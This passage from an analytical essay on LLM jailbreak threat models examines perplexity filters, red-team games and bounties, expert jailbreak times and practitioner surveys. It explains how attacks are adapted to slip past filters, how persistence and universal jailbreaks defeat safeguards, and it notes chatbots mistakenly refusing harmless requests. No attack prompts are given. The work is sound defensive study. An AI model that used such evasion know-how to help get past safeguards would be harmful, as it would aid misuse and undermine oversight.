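and the window fails. With these numbers, the filter tolerates one oddity in every eight tokens, which is about what a typing error or a rare name requires.

That tolerance applies to each window separately. A message could have an unseen bigram at every seventh position and still pass, so 100 tokens could contain about 14 bigrams that never occur in a trillion tokens of text, which few readers would call natural. The filter also checks only neighbouring tokens, not wider grammar or sense, so a meaningless sentence passes if each token often follows the one before it. "Natural text" here means text that passes this count, which differs from what people would judge to be natural.

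Counting has an advantage over scoring with an LLM, because the result doesn't depend on which LLM someone picked. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, the same kind of windowed filter flagged 2.5% of normal prompts when one model supplied the scores and 16% when another did. Scores from counts and scores from an LLM are on different scales, so a threshold of 38,276 isn't laxer than the 1,000 that suited GPT-2. With counts, anyone can also look up which bigram caused a high score and where it came from. Boreiko and colleagues did this for the attacks that worked and found that those attacks relied on bigrams that were absent from real text or rare in it, such as ones specific to Reddit or to computer code.

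### How much the constraint costs an attacker

Boreiko and colleagues adapted well-known attacks to the filter and tried them on ten models whose weights anyone can download. The strongest attack had an average success rate of 0.89 without the filter and 0.82 once adapted to it. On Llama2-7b, a small model that Meta released in 2023, the attack's success rate fell from 0.82 to 0.63. An attack already written in fluent language stayed at 0.13, as one would expect, since it needed no adapting.

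An attacker who knows about the filter loses fairly little. The adapted attack keeps 92% of its successes on average and 77% on Llama2-7b, whereas in 2023 adapting to a perplexity filter ruined the attack. Better search programs may explain part of the difference, but the filters also differed. The 2023 filter flagged 9% of normal prompts, while a filter allowed to block only one window in a thousand has to let much stranger text through.

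The gap between 0.82 and 0.13 matters more to the dispute over realism than the small drop does, because a rule meant to keep attacks close to ordinary text still left the gibberish-like attack far ahead of the fluent one. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that attacks assembled token by token clearly outperform recent attacks written by LLMs. That doesn't conflict with the report by Rando and colleagues that human experts beat automated search, because LLMs, not people, wrote the fluent attacks in this comparison.

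### From "realistic" to "interpretable"

The first version of the paper came out in October 2024 as *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* and was presented at a workshop on red-teaming. It required an attack's text to be natural enough, and the search for that text to stay within a limit on computation, measured in arithmetic operations. Within these limits, even well-adapted attacks struggled to succeed more than 40% of the time against safety-tuned models. According to the abstract, this suggested that current LLMs are safer "in a realistic chat scenario" than people had believed.

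The version published in July 2025 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, replaces "realistic" in the title with "interpretable". It still reports how much computation each attack uses but no longer limits it. The abstract drops the claim about a realistic chat scenario and makes a more modest one, that success rates are lower than earlier work had presented.

The headline result in one version is that the best attacks rarely exceed a 40% success rate, and in the other that the best attack averages 82%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first was measured under a computing budget and the second is an average over ten models without one. Still, the difference shows how much a safety claim can depend on conditions that the phrase "realistic threat model" leaves unstated.

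In their conference summary, Boreiko and colleagues give no reason for either change. They say they aim to compare attacks because attacks are hard to compare, which slows down work on defences.

The later version is easier to defend because a company can enforce a limit on perplexity by running the filter, but it can't limit how much computing an attacker uses to search for prompts on a rented machine. To justify a particular computing budget, researchers would need evidence about what attackers can afford and what a successful jailbreak is worth to them. The budget in the paper also doesn't account for ready-made prompts, which people can copy with almost no computing.

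### What an enforced filter settles

If every message must pass the filter before the model reads it, a company can leave messages that fail the filter out of its threat model without having observed any attackers. Few other assumptions in a threat model are this well justified.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) tested jailbreaks against models together with the filters that check messages and answers. Nearly every technique was detected by at least one filter, so earlier tests on models without filters may have overestimated how well these attacks work in practice.

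But the argument holds only where the filter is running, so the constraint applies only to people who use a hosted service. Anyone can download Llama2-7b, or any of the other nine models in the experiment, and use it without a filter. Jain and colleagues add that someone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, and then doesn't need a jailbreak.

Even on a hosted service, the filter may not run all the time. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for safety tools that developers can add to their applications, describes a perplexity filter that "fails open". If the filter crashes or takes too long, the system logs the failure and lets the message through, and the user sees no error. That is sensible for a company that wants its chatbot to stay up, but the threat model is wrong during an outage. The constraint also doesn't apply to prompt injections in web pages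 and emails that an assistant reads if the company filters only what the user types.

A perplexity filter needs few resources and any company could install one tomorrow, so researchers may reasonably concentrate on attacks that would survive it, whether or not companies run it today. This is a weaker reason to call the threat model "realistic", because it applies equally to every other filter that needs few resources. A company could also install a filter that looks for harmful content, which might catch fluent attacks that pass the perplexity filter. A threat model based on what companies could deploy should include all of these filters. Basing it on what they do deploy would require someone to find out which filters they use.

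### Does the reference text match what users send?

The filter's threshold comes from a collection of text, and the promised 99.9% pass rate applies to text like that collection. Messages people send to a chatbot can differ from it.

Language makes the largest measured difference. Boreiko and colleagues found that their filter rejected 0.3% of English queries, 29% of German ones and 68.7% of Finnish ones. If a service received 900,000 messages in English and 100,000 in German, the filter would block about 2,700 of the English messages and 29,000 of the German ones. To deal with this mismatch between the reference text and its real traffic, the company would have to build new counts that include German, exempt German from the filter, or raise the threshold. An exemption or a higher threshold would let through attacks that the paper's threat model excludes.

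Message length is a less obvious problem. The 99.9% refers to single windows of eight tokens, and Boreiko and colleagues checked the threshold on prompts that averaged 30 tokens. A user who pastes in a contract might send 3,000. That makes 375 windows even without counting the ones that overlap, and if each had an independent 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails would be

1 − 0.999³⁷⁵ ≈ 31%.

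The true figure could be well below this, because strange windows tend to cluster in strange documents, or above it, because the filter also checks overlapping windows. Finding out which would require testing the filter on long messages. The same applies to a conversation of dozens of turns if the filter reads the whole conversation each time.

Code, pasted data and typing errors caused trouble for perplexity filters in 2023 and still do. NVIDIA warns that its perplexity tests are for English only and will produce significantly more false positives on other text, including code. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the same warning about code, web addresses and mathematics, and says one threshold is unlikely to suit all topics. The Gemini team was looking for instructions planted in emails, so it set the threshold using harmless emails.

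A more convincing test would run a filter on a large sample of live traffic and have people check what it flagged. Alon and Kamfonas wrote in 2023 that data on the full range of real interactions would be ideal. The nearest published test since then seems to be in *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026), which set a perplexity filter's threshold on 735 prompts from real users in the OASST1 dataset. Volunteers wrote the OASST1 conversations for an open-source assistant, so these prompts may differ from what people type into a commercial chatbot when they need something done.

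The sample is also too small to check a promise like 99.9%. The paper set its thresholds to block 1% or 5% of normal prompts, which is about 7 or 37 of the 735. At a rate of 0.1%, the expected number of blocked prompts in the whole sample is less than one. As a rough statistical rule, if *n* prompts produce no false alarms, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show that a filter blocks fewer than one normal prompt in a thousand, a company would therefore need about 3,000 representative prompts without a single false alarm, and another 3,000 for each language or type of use it wanted to cover. A large chatbot service receives that many messages very quickly, but outside researchers mostly don't have access to them.

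### A hundred attacks in a million prompts

Suppose the reference text does match, and the filter blocks exactly 0.1% of normal prompts. Out of a million prompts, 100 are attacks, and the filter catches half of them. It then flags

999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 normal prompts, and 100 × 0.5 = 50 attacks.

About one in 21 flagged prompts is an attack. The filter wrongly flags only one normal prompt in a thousand, but normal prompts outnumber attacks by 10,000 to one, so most flagged prompts are normal. Attacks made up just under 1% of the data that Alon and Kamfonas used, a far smaller share than in most experiments but still about 80 times the share in this example.

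Published error rates allow the same calculation. NVIDIA offers two perplexity tests. One flags messages that begin or end with very improbable text. It caught 49 of 50 machine-generated attacks, with 0.04% false positives, though NVIDIA had picked the threshold from the scores of those same 50 attacks. The other flags messages with a high ratio of length to perplexity, which are long and unusually predictable. It caught 31.19% of a broader set of jailbreaks, with 7.44% false positives. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a detector that judges a jailbreak by its effects on the model's answers rather than by how natural the text is. It caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, with 1% false positives.

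| Filter | Normal prompts flagged | Attacks caught out of 100 | Share of flagged prompts that are attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 1,000 | 50 | 1 in 21 |
| NVIDIA, improbable beginning or end | 400 | 98, if all resemble the 50 it was set on | 1 in 5 |
| NVIDIA, length divided by perplexity | 74,400 | 31 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Jain and colleagues, ten-token window | 88,700 | Nearly all, if all are machine-generated | 1 in 890 |
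| *JailbreaksOverTime* | 10,000 | 96, if all would produce harmful answers | 1 in 105 |

The error rates were measured on different sets of prompts, so the table isn't a ranking. But it does show that a false positive rate can look small in a paper and still give a company more false alarms than it can handle.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the company does with flagged prompts. If it blocks them all, the hypothetical filter wrongly blocks 1,000 messages to stop 50 attacks. If one successful attack again counts as much as a hundred wrongly blocked messages, stopping those attacks is worth 5,000 blocked messages, so the filter does more good than harm. With the German-speaking users included, it would do more harm than good, because it would block nearly 32,000 normal messages. If the company instead sends flagged prompts to a slower, more careful check, as Jain and colleagues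 suggested, it would have to check only 1,050 prompts in a million, and most of the affected users would notice only a short delay.

The least reliable figure here is the 50 attacks caught out of 100, because it depends on what attackers send. If all 100 use the strongest attack in the study by Boreiko and colleagues and adapt it to the filter, the study's averages suggest that about 82 will succeed, compared with 89 without the filter. The filter then prevents seven successful attacks but still blocks 1,000 normal prompts. If each attack counts as much as 100 blocked prompts, the seven count for only 700, so the filter does more harm than good. If the attackers don't know about the filter and paste in raw gibberish, it catches nearly all of them and is well worth having.

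A perplexity filter may catch no attacks written in ordinary prose. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, ran 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources against six models, with a perplexity filter at five settings. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 trials. This is strong evidence about those 100 prompts but weaker evidence about others in circulation, because they chose the prompts for being fluent. Perplexity filters can also miss text that isn't fluent. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, compared about 20,000 English prompts with disguised versions of them and found that perplexity alone didn't clearly separate the two.

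The filter's usefulness therefore depends on the mix of gibberish, disguised text and prose that attackers send, and public chat logs can help estimate that mix.

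## Red-team experiments as tests of the assumed attacker

Red-teaming means having people or programs attack a system with permission. A company can do this before it has any record of real attacks, to learn how much effort a certain kind of attacker needs to get past a defence and whether the defence still works once the attacker has seen it in action. Red-teaming doesn't measure how often criminals try, because the testers attack only when invited.

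Red-team results can still correct a threat model. If hobbyists with ordinary accounts succeed within an evening, the company shouldn't assume an attacker needs the model's weights. If paid experts fail for weeks, the company has some reason to worry less about casual users, at least for the requests the experts tried.

### A password game

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, used an online game to model attackers and normal users separately. The security company Lakera runs the game, in which players try to get an LLM to reveal a secret password. More than a million people have played it since May 2023, for a total of over 25 years, or about 13 minutes each.

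Attackers and normal users both have sessions, in which they see the reply to one message before they write the next. Pfister and colleagues score a defence by two rates. The attacker failure rate, AFR, is the expected share of attackers who never get an attack through. The session completion rate, SCR, is the share of normal sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. If each attacker can send only one message, AFR is simply one minus the attack success rate. The developer then tries to maximise

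*V* = (1 − *λ*) · AFR + *λ* · SCR,

where *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on normal users. A defence that blocks everything has an AFR of 1 and an SCR of 0.

Neither rate depends on how common attackers are, so the developer has to bring that in through *λ*. Suppose a share *q* of sessions are attacks, and one successful attack is as bad as *h* blocked normal sessions. The defence with the highest *V* then does the least total damage if

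*λ* = (1 − *q*) / (1 − *q* + *qh*).

If one session in 10,000 is an attack and *h* = 100, *λ* is about 0.99, so almost all the weight falls on normal users. Researchers can estimate AFR from a game, but they need records of deployed systems to estimate *q*.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a real trade-off of this kind. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, found that the new model and its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the change is worthwhile as long as one harmful answer is at least as bad as about 2,200 wrong refusals, and help with a biological weapon is easily that bad.

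Pfister and colleagues ran a randomised version of the game from October 1 to November 7, 2024, and collected 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions from 15,448 players. Each player faced one of three OpenAI models in one of three roles: an open-ended chatbot, a summariser, or a chatbot restricted to certain topics. The first of six levels had no defence, and the second added a short instruction to the model. The next three levels came in random order, and each added one defence: a check for certain words, a second LLM as a checker, or much longer instructions. The last level combined all three.

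The random order lets Pfister and colleagues compare the three single defences fairly. They also don't need an LLM judge to decide whether an attack succeeded, because players must enter the right password to move on.

The combined defence was much stronger than any single defence. Everyone who reached it had already beaten all three single defences, yet only 2.9% of those players beat the combination in the open-ended chatbot, 6.3% in the summariser and 6.4% in the restricted chatbot. When Pfister and colleagues resubmitted the last prompt of each session to each single defence, only 14.5% of the attacks were blocked by all three, so the defences were catching different attacks.

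Narrower roles were harder to attack overall. Against GPT-4, players solved an average of 1.73 levels in the open-ended chatbot, 1.37 in the restricted one and 1.28 in the summariser. But on the last level the open-ended chatbot was the hardest to beat, possibly because only the better players got that far in the other two roles. Any game with levels carries this risk of selection bias, because only the attackers who beat one level go on to the next.

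Pfister and colleagues also simulated a cap that ends a session after three blocked messages. With the combined defence, it stopped 75% of the attacks that no defence had caught by checking messages one at a time. A simple calculation shows why a cap can be so effective. If a filter catches half of all attempts, an attacker who needs ten attempts has a chance of

(1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024 ≈ 5%

of getting through them with fewer than three blocks. A normal user who sends ten messages, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, has about one chance in eight million of reaching three. But this treats every message as independent. A nurse who spends the afternoon asking about overdoses may set off the filter again and again, and an attacker can open another account.

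There is less evidence about normal users than about attackers. Pfister and colleagues used 1,000 general prompts and 60 that they wrote to be borderline, and most defences had very different completion rates on the two sets. They admit that the choice was somewhat arbitrary, because they had no actual application in mind. To test the cap, they randomly combined borderline prompts into sessions as long as the attackers', which may not resemble real users' sessions. They also found that long defensive instructions made the model's answers shorter and changed their content even when it blocked nothing, an effect that SCR does not include.

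AFR depends on how persistent the players are. A session ends when the player finds the password or stops playing, and the average session had about eight prompts. A player who quits out of boredom therefore counts as a failed attacker, but someone who badly wants an answer might send hundreds of messages.

### One attempt or fifteen

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, Jain, Hartmann and Li measured how much persistence helps an attacker. They had LLMs attack other LLMs in 21 scenarios. The attacking model reads each reply and changes its approach, while the defending model has no memory of earlier rounds. Attacks succeeded 0 to 1% of the time when only the first round counted, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time with 15 rounds.

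Repetition alone could explain much of this increase. An attacker who succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has a chance of

1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%

of succeeding at least once in 15. (If the 1% is an average over easy and hard scenarios, repetition would give less than that, and adapting would have to explain more.) An experiment could separate the two by giving the attacker 15 rounds without showing it the replies. The difference matters to a company that is choosing a defence. A cap on attempts works against both, but hiding the reason for a refusal helps only against attackers who learn from it.

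Differences between models also varied across scenarios more than the average rates suggest. Overall, attacks succeeded about equally often against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. The 945 published transcripts include 15 runs per defending model in each scenario, so these rates correspond to nine successful attacks on Opus and one on GPT-5.4. The samples are small, but the 95% confidence intervals (36–80% and 1–30%) don't overlap.

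Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone. A defence that holds against one strong attacker may therefore still be open to others. This is a good argument for public competitions, which CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* calls a unique way to assess security under pressure from attackers. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

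Most published defences have done badly against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 of them, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. Attacks adapted to the perplexity filter succeeded 82% of the time. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked. They say explicitly that they weren't studying how hard it was to break, so a company that wants to know what an attack would cost needs a different experiment.

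Some developers now report results by number of attempts. OpenAI describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 prompt injections against GPT-6 Astra. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those attacks came from earlier competitions, so the test measures how well an attacker does by repeatedly trying attacks from a fixed set. People who design new attacks for Astra might do better.

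### Bounties on deployed safeguards

Companies also pay outsiders to look for new attacks. Anthropic protects some of its models with classifiers, separate programs that check the user's messages and the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that Anthropic trained these programs on artificial examples generated from written rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable. It also reports that Anthropic tested the classifiers with thousands of hours of red-teaming.

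Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a bounty of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of a system Anthropic had not yet released. A universal jailbreak works consistently across many topics. The bounty covered universal jailbreaks that could help someone misuse the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it began with researchers who had taken part in an earlier programme.

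*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the next generation, which judges each answer together with the surrounding conversation to catch harmful content in answers that look innocent alone. To save computing power, it runs a more demanding check only on exchanges that a lighter one has flagged. The paper suggests that training data closer to real traffic could improve the classifiers further, which would help with the mismatch that also affected the perplexity filter.

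Anthropic says that an external bounty on the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. If every hour of searching has the same chance of success, the rule of three puts the rate below 3 per 1,000 hours with 95% confidence, so finding one would take at least 333 hours on average.

Reading the result this way has two problems. First, the hours were spread across many people, and 200 people who each give up after five hours won't find a jailbreak that takes one person 50 hours of building on earlier failures. Second, a large crowd can put in 333 hours quickly. If 1,000 people each spent an hour a day, they could find a universal jailbreak every eight hours on average, and the first finder could publish it for everyone else. A company can't estimate its risk from hours of effort without knowing how many people are trying and how fast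 it can fix what they find.

### What experts need, in hours and dollars

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how long its own experts take to jailbreak AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that got the system to answer requests about biological misuse. The second required a new universal jailbreak and more than 7 hours of work, about 40 times as much effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. It has nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

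The time needed to jailbreak a model in a red-team test applies only to the kind of request tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts it at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so someone who wants help with fraud may meet almost none of the resistance that the 5-hour figure suggests. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, attributes the gains in resistance to companies' work on safeguards, since more capable models aren't noticeably harder to jailbreak.

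AISI's later tests concentrated on hacking. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had chosen for the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks it knew about, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

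*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that FAR.AI ran about 1,500 combinations of mostly public jailbreaks and deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

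| System | Attackers | Requests | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier of two leading systems | UK AISI experts | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two, six months on | UK AISI experts | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI experts | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, before launch | UK AISI experts | Cyber | Found in every round, some within hours |
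| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI, without adapting | Chemical, biological, cyber | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | FAR.AI, without adapting | Chemical, biological, cyber | None found below about $14,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private firms | Forbidden by OpenAI's policies | None that met OpenAI's criteria |

GPT-5.6 looks weak in one row and strong in another. OpenAI fixed the attacks AISI reported, which may account for some of the difference, but the attackers also differed. AISI's experts could respond to what they saw, while FAR.AI tested whether a model meets a minimum standard against existing attacks. FAR.AI's test better represents someone who copies jailbreaks from the internet, and AISI's better represents a skilled and patient attacker. A developer who cites such a figure in a safety case therefore has to say which of these attackers it assumes.

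Expert hours are also becoming a worse measure of the effort an attack takes, because programs do more of the work. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Defenders also automate the search for jailbreaks, and OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (about 80 years on a single GPU) to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

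### How far red-teamers resemble criminals

The players in Lakera's game want to win, and many people who jailbreak chatbots for fun probably want much the same thing, so the game may be quite a good model of them. It is a poor model of a fraudster, who will stop once the work costs more than it earns, or of someone planning a terrorist attack, who may not stop at all. A bounty attracts people who are willing to hand over what they find for up to $25,000. Someone who could make more by using or selling a jailbreak has no reason to take part, so a bounty may miss the people with the most to gain.

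Paid testers are usually more skilled than the average attacker. The four firms that tested GPT-6 Astra had worked with OpenAI over several launches and knew its policies and safeguards. But the average attacker's skill matters only if jailbreaks stay private, because anyone can copy a published prompt. AISI's expectation that a novice would take far longer applies only to a novice working alone.

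Testers don't have to worry about getting caught. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four AISI experts who used thousands of automated questions and prompts to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. A criminal who tried this from one account might lose the account long before the model gave in, and might also attract police attention. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach risk thresholds and suspends or bans some of them. An experiment that leaves the testers' accounts open measures the filter without this protection, so it makes attacks look easier than they are. Testers could instead work under the normal rules and count the accounts they lose, which would let the company include bans when it estimates how hard a jailbreak is.

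Testers often have better access as well. For GPT-6 Astra, the four firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a message, and OpenAI's own red team could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. OpenAI argues that this access makes weaknesses easier to find, so the firms' failure to find a serious jailbreak is stronger evidence than the same failure with ordinary accounts. OpenAI's internal searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company then took steps to fix them. Outsiders have less access than either group, but there are far more of them and they can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale.

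The last difference is whether the attacker needs the answer to work. A player who gets a password finds out at once whether it is right, but someone who asks for a recipe for a toxin may not find out for weeks whether it works, and may not have the skill to follow it. UK AISI warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak address part of this problem by including whether the jailbroken model can still do the task well.

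Disputes over individual jailbreaks are also often about whether the outputs would help an attacker. Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that when a researcher claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a criminal would have little use for a jailbreak that yields only public information.

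A criminal can also need less than a bounty programme requires. Bounties pay for universal jailbreaks, while a criminal might need only one answer and already have most of the others. An experiment that counts only universal jailbreaks gives little evidence of how hard it is to get that one answer.

Experiments can test usefulness directly by giving the model to novices. AISI found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). These volunteers weren't criminals, but like the assumed attacker, they lacked expertise and needed a correct answer. If such volunteers also had to get past the safeguards themselves, using ordinary accounts that the company could ban, the experiment would measure how much help a real novice could get.

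## Surveys of practitioners and audits of research papers

Red-team experiments show what people can do with the access that testers give them, but not how many deployed systems give outsiders the same access. Some researchers have tried to find out by surveying people who build or use AI. Others have checked how well published attacks and benchmarks match conditions outside the laboratory.

### What outsiders can reach

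In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They listed what each of the six most studied attacks on machine learning requires. To poison a model, for example, an attacker must be able to alter its training data. They then asked each participant whether outsiders could access the training data, inputs, outputs or model in one of the participant's projects, and checked which attacks that access would allow.

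| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker must reach | Share of participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoning | Alters training data to make the model worse | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Plants a trigger in the training data and uses it later | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | Alters an input so that the model gets it wrong | Inputs and the model | 4.1% |
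| Evasion, black-box | Does the same without seeing inside the model | Inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Copies a model by querying it | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a record was in the training data | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Works out properties of the training data from the weights | Weights | 4.8% |

Every attack was possible against some participants' systems, but researchers often assume more access than outsiders usually have. The most common arrangement (32.8% of participants) let outsiders send inputs and see outputs but nothing else. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access. White-box access, which Boreiko and colleagues assume their attacker has, was rare. These percentages are of all 271 participants. A quarter of them left at least one access question blank, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

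Researchers also tend to assume that attackers can alter a lot of data. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 had the attacker change 10 to 30% of the training data, and the other three had the attacker change more. Grosse and colleagues compared this with the share of participants' training data that came from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. Of the participants, 30.3% used no public data, and 20.4% got less than a tenth of their data from public sources. Even these shares overstate what most attackers could change, because few people control everything that a company collects from the web.

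Eight of 11 black-box evasion attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants set a limit in that range. More often they allowed no queries (36.5%), fewer than 100 (about 16%) or an unlimited number (about 16%). Systems with no limit also allow these attacks, so the mismatch is smaller than the 4.8% suggests. In total, an attack that needs 500 queries would be possible on 24 to 29% of the systems. Redesigning it to need fewer than 100 would raise that to 44% at most.

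Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through LinkedIn, Twitter, Slack groups and personal contacts between April and July 2023. They put the margin of error at about 6%, but that figure assumes a random sample, and these participants volunteered. More than three-quarters of the participants' companies had headquarters in North America or Europe. The survey also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the results probably provide little evidence about LLM products.

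The 4.1% for white-box access may be too low for those products. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) took a model from someone else and trained it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can practise on it, but the survey counted only access to the participant's own version.

### Exposure and behaviour

Grosse and colleagues measured exposure, meaning what an attacker could reach. Exposure limits behaviour, since nobody can poison data they can't alter, but it doesn't predict what attackers will do. The share of systems that come to harm from a type of attack is

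*H* = *E* · *T* · *S*,

where *E* is the share of systems exposed to it, *T* is the share of those that someone attacks, and *S* is the share of attacked systems on which the attack succeeds. The survey estimates only *E*. About seven times as many systems were open to black-box evasion as to backdoors. But if attackers went after 1% of the systems open to evasion and 10% of those open to backdoors, they would attack 0.35% of all systems with evasion and 0.47% with backdoors.

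Low exposure can result from past attacks, because a company that has been attacked may stop taking queries from the public. Grosse and colleagues found no sign that participants with more security knowledge gave outsiders less access. They suggest that the business model, application or industry may matter more.

Asking practitioners directly about attacks may not help. Grosse and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they would be to notice an attack. The average answer was 50, half of the answers fell between about 25 and 75, and the researchers decided the question was too uninformative to use. If the people who run a system can't say whether they would notice an attack, their report that none has happened is weak evidence. They are more likely to know who has permission to query the model, although they may overlook unintended ways to access it.

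### When the respondents are the attackers

For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 and surveyed 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week.

The answers on prompt injection also measure exposure. At work, 39% of users gave the chatbot material they hadn't created, 24% connected it to other programs, and 12% did both. In their leisure time, 35% shared such material, 16% connected other programs, and 8% did both. Grosse and Ebert stress that these figures don't show that an attack took place, because the material may be harmless or the chatbot may not be vulnerable.

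The answers also give a rough check on the earlier example of a criminal who emails a planted instruction to a million people, which assumed that 1% of them had an assistant that reads and acts on their mail. Of the 906 weekly users, 44 had connected a chatbot to their email in their leisure time. About 36% of the adults screened used a chatbot weekly, so this is about 1.7% of UK adults. Some of those chatbots may only have helped to write emails, and the share has probably risen since 2024.

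For jailbreaks, the survey measures attackers' behaviour, because its respondents include the users who attempt them. A chatbot had refused a request from 351 participants, and 231 of them (about two-thirds) had tried to make it answer anyway. Those 231 were just over a quarter of all weekly users. Their reasons were divided almost equally between entertainment, exploring what the chatbot could do, and wanting the information.

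Not all of these attempts were jailbreaks in the usual sense. One participant was writing a book, and the chatbot wouldn't describe a gory scene. Another had been misunderstood and wrote, "I was doing nothing wrong". The question counts both people who argued with a mistaken refusal and people who wanted something dangerous. Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of these attempts.

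The survey also had no question about what people typed, so it can't show whether jailbreakers use gibberish or prose. A sample of 906 is too small to find rare attackers. If one user in 10,000 wanted help with a weapon, the expected number in the sample would be 0.09, and any such user in the sample would have little reason to admit it, even anonymously.

A similar survey of companies that build LLM products would need questions about what text the model reads, which tools it can use without confirmation, and which filters run on each route to the model. The answers would show how many products resemble the one Boreiko and colleagues assume, in which a filter checks everything that reaches the model.

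### Eight attacks from the real world

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies shouldn't pay for models trained to resist attacks. Their break-even calculation is similar to the earlier one for image classifiers. If a normal model is 95% accurate, 1% of its inputs are attacks and all mistakes are equally bad, a perfectly resistant model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, even before counting the extra cost of training it.

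Raff and colleagues say they relied on their judgment to estimate how common different attacks are. They rated white-box attacks as impractical. For attackers with less access, they rated poisoning as unrealistic and evasion as realistic. They put the likelihood of poisoning at about zero, while Grosse and colleagues thought that an attack altering 5% of the training data could affect about 40% of the systems in their survey. Both estimates could be right, since the first is about how often attackers try poisoning and the second is about how many systems they could affect.

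To support their ratings, Raff and colleagues examined eight attacks that others had presented as practical or real, mostly from a public collection kept by the research organisation MITRE. For each attack, they asked whether the attacker had an easier route to the same goal, whether the attack would achieve what a real attacker wants, and whether ordinary controls outside machine learning would have largely prevented it. They also noted whether it was only an academic demonstration or came from someone who reported it to the company.

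| Case | Easier route? | Attacker's goal missed? | Ordinary controls enough? | Other doubts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware with harmless text added to fool an antivirus program | No | No | No | Reported to the company; criminal use unconfirmed |
| Copying a machine-translation service | No | Yes | No | Academic |
| Leak of a face-recognition service's code and training data | No | No | No | Reported to the company; criminal use unconfirmed |
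| Printed patch on a hat to avoid face recognition | Yes | Yes | No | Academic |
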